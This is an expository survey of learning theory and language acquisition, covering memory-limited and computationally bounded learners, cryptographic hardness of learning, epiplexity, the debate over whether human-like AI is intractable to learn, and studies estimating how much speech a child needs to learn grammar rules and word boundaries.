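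A learner can do better by choosing which examples to keep. In the table, a learner that keeps 12 permanently rules out C and D. When it later sees 17, which has remainder 5, it can also rule out A and B and generate from all of E. Other sets of five languages may be harder, but each stored example removes at least one candidate, so the learner does at least as well as a memoryless learner that started with fewer languages. With five candidates, one chosen example guarantees coverage of at least 1/3, two guarantee at least 1/2, and three guarantee full coverage.

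These figures use a lenient standard, because the learner must keep returning to the stated coverage but need not maintain it at every step. They also measure coverage by the highest share that keeps recurring as one counts further through the target language. With the lowest such share instead, the guarantee for a memoryless learner can fall to zero with only three languages. For infinite lists of languages, neither measure gives a positive guarantee.

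Memory limits more easily prevent exact identification. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a learner that forgets its examples and remembers only its last guess. They give it three candidate languages: the multiples of 3 together with 1, the multiples of 3 together with 2, and the multiples of 3 together with both. A learner with full memory can identify the language by tracking which of the numbers 1 and 2 have appeared. The forgetful learner has to distinguish having seen neither number, only 1, only 2, and both. It has only three possible guesses, so it must make the same guess in two of these four situations. It then responds in the same way to the same later examples, even when the right answers differ.

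The learner fails here because it has no other way to store information. With a fourth label, it could solve the example. A learner that can describe the same language in many ways can also store some information about past examples in its choice of description. *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information* (Kötzing and Seidel, 2020) shows that such a learner can identify the same classes of languages as one that has a separate memory and uses finitely many of its states.

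The failure also disappears if the learner's final answer may differ from the target on finitely many strings. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a learner that remembers only its last guess can then succeed on every finite class. The learner orders the candidates with narrower languages first, keeps each guess until an example contradicts it, and then moves to the next. The paper compares such a learner to a programmer who knows C except for some obsolete features. In the three-language example, the candidates differ only on the numbers 1 and 2, so any of them would be acceptable.

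### Data that only an unlimited learner can predict

A learner may have plenty of memory and still lack the time to work out what its data imply. The clearest examples come from pseudorandom generators, which are programs that turn a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. No efficient algorithm must be able to tell the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage, where an efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator meets this requirement exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of its output noticeably better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues give an everyday example from the software library Jax, which produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

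Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A learner with unlimited computation can try every seed. After it sees a little more than 128 bits of the output, almost certainly only one seed fits them, and the learner can predict the rest perfectly. A computer that checked a billion seeds per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

Solomonoff's theorem bounds the ideal learner's total squared error. If the generator program takes 2,000 bits, the program and seed together take 2,128 bits, so the total error is at most about 740, however long the output continues. An efficient learner can do no better than to give each bit a probability of about one half, so its squared error is about 1/4 per bit, or about 250,000 over a million bits.

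In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that even simple rules can be hard to learn. In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make as many labeled examples as they like by encrypting random messages and labeling each result with the last bit of the original. A learner that could efficiently use these examples to predict the label of a new encrypted message, even slightly better than chance, would break RSA.

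Kearns and Valiant showed how to build this kind of problem into several simple classes of rules, including finite-state machines, which recognize the regular languages. Gold proved that a learner with labeled examples can identify the regular languages in the limit, but if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on all of them. Another of the classes is shallow circuits of threshold units, a simple type of neural network. Some setting of such a network's parameters computes the right labels, but under the same assumption no efficient training procedure could always find that setting from the examples. Many rules in these classes are nevertheless easy to learn.

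Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, ask the same question about generation. They use a framework that De, Diakonikolas and Servedio introduced in 2015, in which a language is the set of n-bit strings that satisfy some rule from a known class. The learner receives random members of the language and must produce a sampler, a program that turns random bits into strings whose distribution is close to uniform over the language. If the permitted difference from uniform is 1%, at most 1% of the sampler's output can fall outside the language. The output also can't be limited to a small part of the language, which the earlier theorems allowed.

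An unlimited learner can succeed with a number of examples that grows with the VC dimension of the class. It picks the narrowest language that contains all the examples and samples from it. Because the examples are random members of the target, a much narrower language is unlikely to contain all of them.

An efficient learner may fail even when the other parts of the task are easy. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this for a class of languages, assuming that a certain kind of digital signature is secure. For this class, efficient programs can find a rule that fits any set of labeled examples, and can count and sample the members of a language given its rule. But no efficient learner can turn examples of an unknown language into a good sampler. Digital signatures illustrate why, because someone with the secret key can sign any number of messages, while someone who has only seen signed messages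 can check whether a signature is valid but can't produce one for a new message.

Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a class of languages for which the opposite holds. Under a similar assumption, no efficient learner can predict labels for this class with few mistakes when an opponent chooses the examples, but an efficient learner can learn to sample from every language in it. A proof that one task is hard for a class of languages therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a different task on the same class.

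### How secure the assumptions are

Pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. But nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, by showing that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly. Raz's memory bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption like this. He used it to design an encryption scheme that is provably secure against eavesdroppers with limited memory. If the key is a million bits long, an eavesdropper would need at least 5 gigabytes of memory or an exponential number of messages to break the scheme.

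Pseudorandom generators rely on the assumption that no efficient method can predict their output. A somewhat faster attack would not refute this assumption as long as its running time still grew exponentially. Smaller differences in speed may also matter to actual learners. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the gap between quadratic or cubic time and higher powers could be relevant to the attention mechanism in transformers. Theorems about that gap would need more precise assumptions than those of cryptography, and a small reduction in an exponent could refute those more precise assumptions.

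### Epiplexity and the idea of a ceiling

Standard information theory does not describe what a limited learner gains from data. The million pseudorandom bits contain only 128 bits of information by the standard measure, because a 128-bit seed determines them all, but a limited learner cannot predict them. Finzi and colleagues therefore define two quantities that depend on how much time the learner has.

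They begin with all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program's probabilities. The sum is the description length from the earlier theorems, with a time limit added. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the patterns available within the time limit. The average number of bits needed to encode the data with that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what remains unpredictable.

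Truly random bits have almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than a very short one that gives every string the same probability. Endlessly alternating zeros and ones have little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. A learner whose time limit is a fixed power of the data's length cannot tell pseudorandom data from random data. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity and close to the maximum time-bounded entropy.

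Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate epiplexity. In the simpler of their two methods, they train a network on one token after another and record its loss on each token before it has learned from that token. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is a triangle, so the estimate is ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. With random data, the curve would be flat and the estimated epiplexity zero. The time-bounded entropy is the final loss, here 4 bits per token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the data to be described. They repeat this for networks of different sizes and different amounts of training, and choose the combination with the shortest total description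 for a given amount of computation.

This method has no rigorous way to separate patterns from noise. The other method trains one network on data generated by another and adds up the differences between their predictions. It is rigorous but harder to carry out. The simpler method usually gives higher estimates of epiplexity, though the two largely agree on which datasets have more of it. Both use neural networks in place of all possible programs, so the results also depend on what these networks can represent and how well they train.

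Finzi and colleagues claim that a limited observer can learn more structure than the program that generated the data contains. Their example is the Game of Life, whose rules fit in a few lines. A glider is a group of five cells in the game that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps, an unlimited observer can apply the rules to the whole grid 4,000 times. An observer with little time can instead learn how gliders move and shift the shape diagonally by 1,000 cells. A good program for this second observer might also include other shapes and what happens when they collide, which could make it much longer than the rules. They make a similar point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that ended up with a large trained network although it started with only a game's short rules and learned by playing against itself.

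Mathematical support for this claim is still limited. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this rate is very slow and far below what measurements suggest for some natural data.

The definition of epiplexity limits the time a program takes to run but not the time needed to find it. For example, if messages are encrypted with one fixed key, a decryption program containing the private key is short and fast. Epiplexity could therefore count the key as structure, even though no efficient learner could discover it from the messages. Finzi and colleagues mention a possible remedy of considering only the models that a particular training procedure can reach.

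An ideal learner still sets an upper limit on how well a limited learner can predict. Raising the time limit never lengthens the shortest total description of the data. An unlimited observer of the Game of Life could also work out how gliders move whenever it needed to know. But a limited learner may store more structure than an ideal learner, including rules of thumb that the ideal learner has no use for, so one cannot list what the limited learner will know by starting with what the ideal learner knows and removing whatever is too difficult.

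### The argument that human-like behavior is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the near future are therefore "at best decoys". Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their proof and disputes it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

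The proof concerns a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has access to as many examples of human behavior as she can use, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She needs a method that finds a program, no longer than some limit, that responds to situations as a person might. On average, the program only has to do slightly better than choosing responses at random. If 50 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. Her method only has to find such a program some of the time.

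They connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable if, as most researchers believe, a large family of famously hard problems has no fast solution.

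Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If it found a program that predicted new labels better than chance, then a perfect program must exist. If it repeatedly failed to find such a program, then probably no perfect program exists. Her method would solve an intractable problem, so she cannot have such a method.

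Guerzhoy objects that the source of the examples changes partway through this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behavior, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Her method might succeed with people but fail with those other sources, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If AI-by-Learning were defined to require a method that works for every such source, the proof would be valid, but it would show only that no efficient learner can learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

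He also shows that the argument would lead to false conclusions. The proof uses no facts about human behavior, so one could replace human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The same would follow for deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which takes a few lines of code.

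Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealized conditions make the result a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Dr. Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, has some advantages over a real one, such as unlimited access to examples. But Guerzhoy points out that she also has to handle sources that may be much harder than human behavior, so her task isn't necessarily easier than the real one.

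One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behavior includes hard problems. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand, and a learner might not be able to predict the results. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually do such calculations on paper. The calculation may be much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, predicting the results may be impossible, but that isn't a natural test of whether a system is human-like. He adds that most of the complicated procedures people follow already exist as computer code, which could be in a learner's training data.

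A summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, calls the problem hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a qualification that the paper's abstract omits. Practical learners do make such assumptions. Guerzhoy gives the example of the convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image and so has an inductive bias that suits photographs. A design that suited human behavior could make learning feasible even if a general search were infeasible.

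Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, and the low success rate in the theorem makes the practical conclusion even harder to defend. Writing is a form of human behavior, and language models trained on human writing predict it far better than chance. Their success does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows across all efficiently sampled sources. Guerzhoy also does not claim to have proved that human-like cognition is feasible to learn. Proving that it is or is not feasible would require a mathematical description of human behavior, which no one has.

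## Calculations of how much speech an ideal child would need

Chater's estimate that about 100 sentences could teach a child subject–verb agreement relied on a guess that the rule takes 100 bits to state. In *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Hsu and Chater (2010) wrote out 19 rules of English and measured the length of each instead of guessing it. They then used large collections of speech and writing to find how often each rule mattered, and calculated how many years an ideal learner would need to learn it. Linguists had described several of these rules as impossible to learn without inborn knowledge of language.

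### The cost of a rule and what it saves

English speakers say both *I gave some money to the museum* and *I gave the museum some money*. They say *I donated some money to the museum*, but not *I donated the museum some money*. A child who treats *give* and *donate* as the same kind of verb will assume that *donate* also allows both forms, and nothing the child hears will contradict this.

Hsu and Chater compare two grammars that differ only in how they treat *give* and *donate*. The shorter grammar puts both verbs in one category, which takes the direct form (*gave the museum some money*) 80% of the time and the form with *to* 20% of the time. The longer grammar puts *donate* in its own category, which always takes the form with *to*. In that grammar, *give* takes the direct form 87% of the time and the form with *to* 13% of the time.

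Hsu and Chater first count the extra bits in the longer grammar. As with sentences, a symbol takes fewer bits if it makes up a larger share of the total. Each probability, stated to two decimal places, takes 6.6 bits. Because the two grammars are otherwise identical, they don't have to write out the rest of English and need only a rough figure for the total number of symbols. The separate category for *donate* adds 44.9 bits if that total is 200 and 89.7 bits if it is 100,000, the two values they tried.

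Next they count the bits saved. Whenever *donate* occurs, the shorter grammar uses log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, to record that the form with *to* followed. The longer grammar uses none. Its probabilities for *give* are also more accurate, and with that included the saving is 2.6 bits per occurrence of *donate* in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, 90% of them written. Dividing the cost by the saving gives the number of occurrences needed:

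89.7 bits ÷ 2.6 bits per occurrence ≈ 34 occurrences

Hsu and Chater assume that a child hears 6 million words a year. If *donate* is as frequent in that speech as in the British National Corpus, the child hears it 15.7 times a year, so hearing it 34 times takes about 2.2 years. With the smaller grammar, 17 times is enough, which takes 1.1 years.

The least reliable figure here is the 15.7 occurrences of *donate*, since few toddlers are likely to hear the word more than once a month. Hsu and Chater's sample of speech to children contained only 342,202 words, about three weeks' worth at the rate they used. Only four of the 19 rules came up often enough to measure. For the other 15, they used the British National Corpus and the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which then had 385 million words.

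### Rules that take days and rules that take centuries

The estimates differ enormously from rule to rule. These are some of them, in years, with the larger figure for the size of the grammar:

| Sentence that the rule forbids | Speech to children | British corpus | American corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jimmy is shorter than she's* | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *What's it?* | 0.008 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| *I donated the museum some money* | – | 2.2 | 1.7 |
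| *I fell the ball* | – | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| *I'm gonna the store* | 0.58 | 11.7 | 57.6 |
| *I created her a sculpture* | – | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| *Who do you think that called mom?* | – | 757 | 118 |
| *Which team do you wanna win?* | – | 9,427 | 38,442 |

A rule is easy to learn if it is short, if it applies often, and if the forbidden form would otherwise be common. *Donate* is fairly rare, but *give* takes the direct form so often that its absence with *donate* is conspicuous. The rule about *that* is hard to learn because speakers already leave out *that* in about 95% of the cases where they could use it. The rule therefore saves only log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, per omission, and it takes 417 bits itself. The *wanna* rule concerns questions in which the team wins, not those in which somebody beats the team. Relevant sentences occur less than once a year in the two full corpora.

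The choice of corpus can change an estimate a hundredfold. When adults speaking to children could say either *gonna* or *going to*, they said *gonna* about 60% of the time, compared with 5% in the American corpus. The more often learners hear *gonna*, the sooner they have reason to notice that nobody says *gonna the store*.

People still learn even the rules at the bottom of the table. Hsu and Chater cite a study in which most fifth graders failed to spot an ungrammatical *that*, but say that most young adults know the rule. A real learner cannot outdo an ideal one that has the same data and assumptions, so people must have different data or assumptions from those in the calculation. They may learn a broader rule that covers many more sentences, which would give them far more evidence than Hsu and Chater counted. They may also use intonation, gestures and the situation, or have inborn expectations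 about language. The long estimates are consistent with any of these explanations, so they don't show that anything is inborn.

The short estimates show only that an ideal learner would prefer the correct grammar to one particular alternative, but a learner would first have to think of the correct grammar. In a 2013 review, Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating one over-general grammar does not show that a learner can choose correctly among infinitely many. Hsu and Chater left the search for the correct grammar out of their calculations because it is intractable for natural language. They therefore measure whether the speech contains the necessary information, and assume that finding the right grammar takes no effort.

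### Testing the estimates on people

Hsu and Chater checked some of their figures against earlier experiments on children. In one, by Theakston, 8-year-olds judged ungrammatical sentences with verbs such as *vanish*, *fall* and *pour*. Children accepted the mistakes more readily when the estimated learning time for the verb's rule was longer, except for *pour*. This comparison covered only eight verbs.

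In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) ran a larger test with 200 adult and teenage native speakers. They dropped four of the 19 rules because English speakers break them. The American corpus contains 3,678 sentences in which *hit* has no object, such as *The storm hit*, and 1,961 in which *strike* has none. In 2010 Hsu and Chater had listed the supposed rule for *strike* among the most learnable. Their method could not have exposed the error, because it requires the researcher to decide in advance which grammar is correct.

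For each of the remaining 15 rules, the participants rated sentences from two groups of four. One group for *donate* was:

- (a) *Tom donated the hospital a large amount of money.*
- (b) *Tom donated a large amount of money to the hospital.*
- (c) *Tom gave the hospital a large amount of money.*
- (d) *Tom gave a large amount of money to the hospital.*

Each person saw only one sentence from a group and rated it from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (extremely odd). Hsu and colleagues calculated (a − b) − (c − d) from the average ratings. The first difference measures how much worse the forbidden form sounds. Subtracting the second removes any general dislike of the direct form, which would also affect *give*.

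They predicted that this score would be higher for rules with shorter estimated learning times. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of learnability (one divided by the estimated years) was 0.67 for the first set of sentences and 0.63 for the second, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Both correlations were statistically significant. Frequency could also explain the scores, since people may be surer about words and constructions they meet often. The logarithm of frequency correlated with the scores at 0.43 and 0.38, and neither correlation was significant.

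That comparison does not by itself show that learnability is the better predictor. The estimated time is the number of occurrences needed divided by the number per year, so frequency is already part of learnability. In the American figures from 2010, the two measures correlate at about 0.8. With only 15 rules, the gap between 0.67 and 0.43 could easily be partly due to chance. Still, learnability and the judgments remain correlated at about 0.6 in both sets after controlling for frequency with the standard partial correlation formula, so the calculation probably captures something beyond frequency. Hsu and colleagues point to *suggest*, which is rare but whose missing form is conspicuous, and to *that*, which is more common but has a complicated rule.

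Complexity is also confounded with the kind of construction. The nine verb rules in the test each take 89.7 bits, four of the contraction rules each take 201.6 bits, and only *wanna* and *that* have a bit count not shared with another rule. If people judge misused verbs more harshly than misused contractions for some unrelated reason, the difference could look like an effect of complexity. The second set of sentences is of limited help in ruling this out, because it tests the same 15 rules on the same people.

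The experiment also measured how firmly people know the rules, not when they learned them. An ideal learner of this type adopts a rule all at once, and Hsu and colleagues conjecture that people are also more confident about rules that need less data. The participants' average age was 27, and by the estimates from the American corpus, a 27-year-old should not yet have learned five of the 15 rules. (The 2011 paper gives 3,800 years for *wanna*, which is a tenth of the earlier figure but still far more than 27.) Hsu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a ranking, which predicts human judgments moderately well. Several of the figures are wrong as forecasts of whether someone will acquire a rule in a lifetime.

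### Learning a whole grammar at once

Hsu and Chater test rules one at a time. Perfors and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to ask what a learner could infer about a language as a whole, because evidence for one rule can support another. Their main example is the way English forms questions. From *The boy who is smiling is happy*, speakers form *Is the boy who is smiling happy?* Moving the first *is* to the front would give the ungrammatical *Is the boy who smiling is happy?* The correct rule moves the *is* of the main clause, so a child needs to treat the sentence as phrases inside phrases and not just as a row of words. Chomsky suggested that a person might go through life without hearing a sentence that settles which rule is right.

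Perfors and colleagues asked whether ordinary speech to a child shows that language has this hierarchical structure, even if the decisive questions never occur. They took 21,671 sentences that adults had said to a boy called Adam and replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary verb. This left 2,336 different patterns. They then compared several grammars:

- a plain list of all 2,336 patterns
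- a grammar that lets any category follow any other
- three regular grammars, which build sentences in a straight line
- two context-free grammars, which allow phrases inside phrases.

The list fits the data perfectly but is very long, while the grammar that allows everything is very short but fits badly. Perfors and colleagues gave each type of grammar the same prior probability and, within a type, favored shorter grammars. A context-free grammar offered the best balance between length and fit, so an ideal learner that could represent both kinds of grammar would conclude that English is hierarchical.

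The whole collection probably comes to less than nine days of speech at Hsu and Chater's rate, since the different patterns average 6.6 words and the common ones are shorter. But the learner had considerable help. It was given the word categories, and Perfors and colleagues removed about 4,000 ungrammatical or complicated sentences. They argue that removing the complicated ones worked against their conclusion, because context-free grammars do better as the input becomes more complex.

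They also wrote the main grammars by hand, because no search method could reliably find the best context-free grammar for so much text. For regular grammars, they also ran an automatic search. This is a reasonable way to test their claim, since a better context-free grammar would only strengthen it. But it means that, like Hsu and Chater, they measured which grammar the data favor and left open how a child would search for it. They describe this search as "another side of learnability".

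### Few examples and a long search

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a learner that does its own search for hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a short program made from basic operations, such as joining strings, tossing a coin and letting a program call itself. Shorter programs generally have a higher prior probability. Given the strings *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, for example, the learner finds a program that writes an *a* and a *b*, then tosses a coin to decide whether to run itself again and put the result between them.

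They tested it on 56 artificial languages, including regular, context-free and more complex ones. It learned most of them, often from fewer than ten strings. In one language, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s and then the same number of *c*'s. The learner had nearly mastered this language after about 10 strings, whereas a learner that only memorized what it saw would have needed about 100,000. A simplified English grammar, with parts of speech in place of words, took a few hundred strings.

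Yang and Piantadosi judged whether the learner had mastered a language by comparing the most common strings from each program with those of the target language. They compared 25 strings for most of the languages and 100 for the simplified English. After 200 examples of the simplified English, the learner's best hypotheses still disagreed about rare strings. A learner can therefore succeed by this measure without identifying the language exactly.

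The search took far more computation than the small number of examples might suggest. The program proposed random changes to its current hypothesis and tended to keep those that raised the posterior probability. It ran several searches in parallel, some of which accepted worse hypotheses more often to avoid getting stuck. Depending on the language, this took between one minute and seven days on a group of servers. For the simplified English, Yang and Piantadosi ran 90 parallel threads for seven days, which would have taken 630 days if run one after another.

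Yang and Piantadosi also had to change how the learner scored its hypotheses to help the search. Under the ordinary likelihood, a program that produces *aaa* gets no credit for the string *aaab*, so it scores no better on that string than a program that gets every character wrong. They assumed that the end of a string may have been randomly altered, which gives partial credit to programs that get the beginning right. An unlimited learner would not need this change, because it could compare all the programs directly.

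The learner did poorly on some languages even though its programs can express any computation. It had difficulty with strings that contain equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in any order, and it only approximated a small model of English auxiliary verbs. Yang and Piantadosi attribute the second result to the complexity of the language and the limits of their search. They do not claim that children search in the same way, so the days of computing do not indicate how much computation a child needs. The computing time does show that a learner can need a great deal of computation even when it needs very few examples.

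### Whether these models learn what children know

It can take less information to specify a huge space of possible grammars than to specify a single grammar. Yang and Piantadosi illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book. The phrase "all possible books" describes the whole library, while a description of one typical book would be much longer. This answers some critics' objection that a learner equipped with many possible grammars has more built in than a child born with one, although a larger space can also make the right grammar harder to find.

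Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues (2011) raise a more serious objection. They argue that the original puzzle was also about how speakers connect sentences with meanings, not only about which strings of words are grammatical. Speakers can use *Can eagles that fly eat?* to ask whether eagles that fly can eat, but not whether eagles that can fly eat, although that would be a sensible question. A model that learns only which sentences are possible does not learn this restriction on meaning, which children do learn.

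Berwick et al. credit Perfors and colleagues with studying structure as well as strings, but say the result still falls short. A grammar can produce sentences with phrases inside phrases and also contain a rule that ignores those phrases, such as "move the first auxiliary verb to the front". Showing that a learner would choose a hierarchical grammar therefore doesn't show that it would choose rules that depend on the hierarchy. *Poverty of the stimulus* (2012), a post on a mathematical linguistics blog, largely agrees with Berwick et al. and criticizes such models for remaining tied to strings.

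Perfors and colleagues accept much of this. They say they were not trying to explain how children learn the question rule, and that their context-free grammars do not represent a question as a changed version of a statement. They claim only that a learner need not be born knowing that syntax is hierarchical. The objection does not refute that claim, but the claim covers only part of what children know about questions.

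The objection also doesn't show that the rest is unlearnable. These models had no information about meaning, while children can often tell from the situation what a speaker means. In their 2013 review, Hsu and colleagues extend Solomonoff's theorem to learning from sentences paired with their meanings. If the pairs are drawn independently, an ideal learner's total error is again finite, so it can infer meanings from sentences, and sentences from meanings, with ever smaller error. This result assumes that the child can work out the meanings from context, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough. None of these studies estimates how many sentences, paired with their meanings, a child would need to learn that *Can eagles that fly eat?* is a question about eating.

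## Simulations that run one model with and without limits

People differ from an ideal learner in their data and assumptions as well as their limits, so a mismatch between the two can have several causes. A simulation can keep the data and assumptions fixed and change only the limits. Pearl and colleagues did this for finding words in unbroken speech. They took a model from *A Bayesian Framework for Word Segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) and ran it with one ideal procedure and three limited ones.

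### The model and the ideal procedure

The model calculates the prior probability of each division of the speech into words as if a speaker had produced the words one at a time. In the first version, words are independent of one another, and the probability that the next word is w is

P(w) = (n(w) + α × P₀(w)) / (n + α)

Here n is the number of words so far, n(w) is how many of them were w, and P₀(w) is the probability of producing w by stringing sounds together at random. Goldwater and colleagues mostly set α to 20. At that setting, if 40 of the first 1,000 words were *the*, the next word has about a 4% chance of being *the*, and all possible new words together have about a 2% chance. The model therefore favors a small vocabulary, and it favors short words because P₀ is higher for them.

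In the second version, each word helps to predict the next. The probability that w follows the word v is

P(w after v) = (n(v,w) + β × P₁(w)) / (n(v) + β)

where n(v,w) is the number of times w has already followed v, and P₁(w) is higher for words that have followed many different words. Pearl and colleagues set β to 10. This version can represent the fact that *that* often follows *what's*.

The ideal procedure begins with word boundaries in random places. It calculates the probability of a boundary in one gap between two sounds, given all the other boundaries in the collection. It then inserts or removes the boundary at random according to that probability and moves to the next gap. After 20,000 passes through the collection, the resulting division should be a typical draw from the posterior. Goldwater and colleagues checked this by starting with no boundaries, a boundary in every gap,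 and random boundaries, and the results were almost the same.

### Three limited procedures

All the limited procedures take the utterances in order:

- The best-guess learner finds the most probable division of each utterance, given the words it has counted so far. It adds those words to its counts and never returns to the utterance.
- The random-choice learner works in the same way but picks a division at random, so that a division with a probability of 75% has a 75% chance of being picked.
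- The recent-memory learner makes 20,000 decisions about single boundaries after each utterance. It can return to earlier utterances but concentrates on recent ones.

The recent-memory learner reconsiders a gap with probability proportional to 1/b^d, where b is how many gaps back it lies and d sets how quickly memory fades. The learner makes about 176 million decisions, 11% of the ideal learner's total.

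Pearl and colleagues used 9,790 utterances spoken to young children, written as strings of sounds. The utterances contain 33,399 words, of which 1,321 are different. The learners trained on about 8,800 utterances and then divided the rest into words. The scores are averages over five such splits of the data.

The F-score combines precision, the share of the learner's words that are correct, with recall, the share of the true words that it found. Suppose a learner hears *look at the doggie* and *look at the kitty* and divides them into *lookat the doggie* and *lookat thekitty*. Two of its five words are correct, so precision is 40%. It found two of the eight true words, so recall is 25%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 31. The vocabulary score is calculated the same way but counts each different word once.

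| Learner | Words, independent | Words, predictive | Vocabulary, independent | Vocabulary, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 54.8 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 69.1 |
| Best-guess | 65.9 | 69.4 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Random-choice | 58.5 | 39.8 | 51.8 | 36.5 |
| Recent-memory | 67.8 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 62.6 |

With independent words, the best-guess and recent-memory learners were clearly better at finding words than the ideal learner. The random-choice learner's small lead was not statistically reliable. With predictive words, the recent-memory learner's lead over the ideal learner was not reliable either, and the ideal learner had the best vocabulary.

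The recent-memory learner also favored recent speech only weakly in the second version. Pearl and colleagues chose the value of d that worked best in each version, which was 1 for independent words and 0.25 for predictive words. If the learner can reach back over half an hour of speech, about 32% of its decisions concern the latest utterance when d is 1, but fewer than 1% do when d is 0.25.

Assuming that each word helps predict the next, rather than that words are independent, raised the ideal learner's word score by about 17 points and lowered the random-choice learner's by about 19. Pearl and colleagues suggest that keeping track of word pairs gives a learner many more possibilities to search, and that some limited learners cannot recover from early mistakes. When the random-choice learner picks a bad division, the fragments enter its counts and become more likely to be picked again. Under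 the predictive assumption, it found 85% of the true boundaries, but only 55% of the boundaries it inserted were correct. The ideal learner's scores correctly predicted which assumption would give the other two limited learners higher word scores, but predicted the wrong one for this learner.

A larger collection of 28,391 utterances gave similar word scores. When the learners assumed that words occur independently, the recent-memory learner scored 64.1 and the ideal learner 54.3, though the ideal learner's vocabulary was now slightly better.

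### How a limit can offset a false assumption

The ideal learner does badly when it assumes that words are independent, because it follows this false assumption too closely. In this collection, *that* makes up 2.4% of all words but 46% of the words that come after *what's*. If words were independent, *what's that* would occur about 14 times, but it occurs 263 times. The model that assumes independence can account for this only by treating *what'sthat* as a single word. Encoding the phrase as two words takes about 11 bits each time. Encoding it as one word with the same frequency takes about 7 bits each time, plus a one-time addition for the new vocabulary entry.

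Goldwater and colleagues showed that the ideal learner still joins words into phrases when it has a better idea of what words look like. They gave it the true list of 1,321 words and made anything else extremely improbable as a new word. More than a fifth of the words it identified were still joined phrases.

A limited learner is less likely to detect that *what's* and *that* keep occurring together. When it first encounters the phrase, it has no evidence that the phrase is common, so it may well divide it correctly. It then counts *what's* and *that* as separate words, which makes the correct division more likely the next time. The ideal learner has access to the whole collection and can go back and undo these correct divisions. In one test set, Pearl and colleagues counted the errors on frequent items that only one of the two learners made. The ideal learner joined words 749 times, as in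 *doyou* and *itsa*, while the recent-memory learner split words 62 times, as in *ring ing* and *flower s*.

The recent-memory learner seems to have benefited from being unable to survey and revise the whole collection. Pearl and colleagues cut the ideal procedure to 2,000 passes, so that both learners made about the same number of decisions. On one test set, the recent-memory learner scored 69.8 and the ideal learner 55.4, even though the ideal learner's division was more probable under the model (log probability −18,077, compared with −19,959). With only 100 decisions per utterance, the recent-memory learner's score fell to 51.1, so the benefit did not come from doing less computation. Pearl and colleagues relate the benefit to the psychologist Elissa Newport's hypothesis that children's limited processing helps them learn language.

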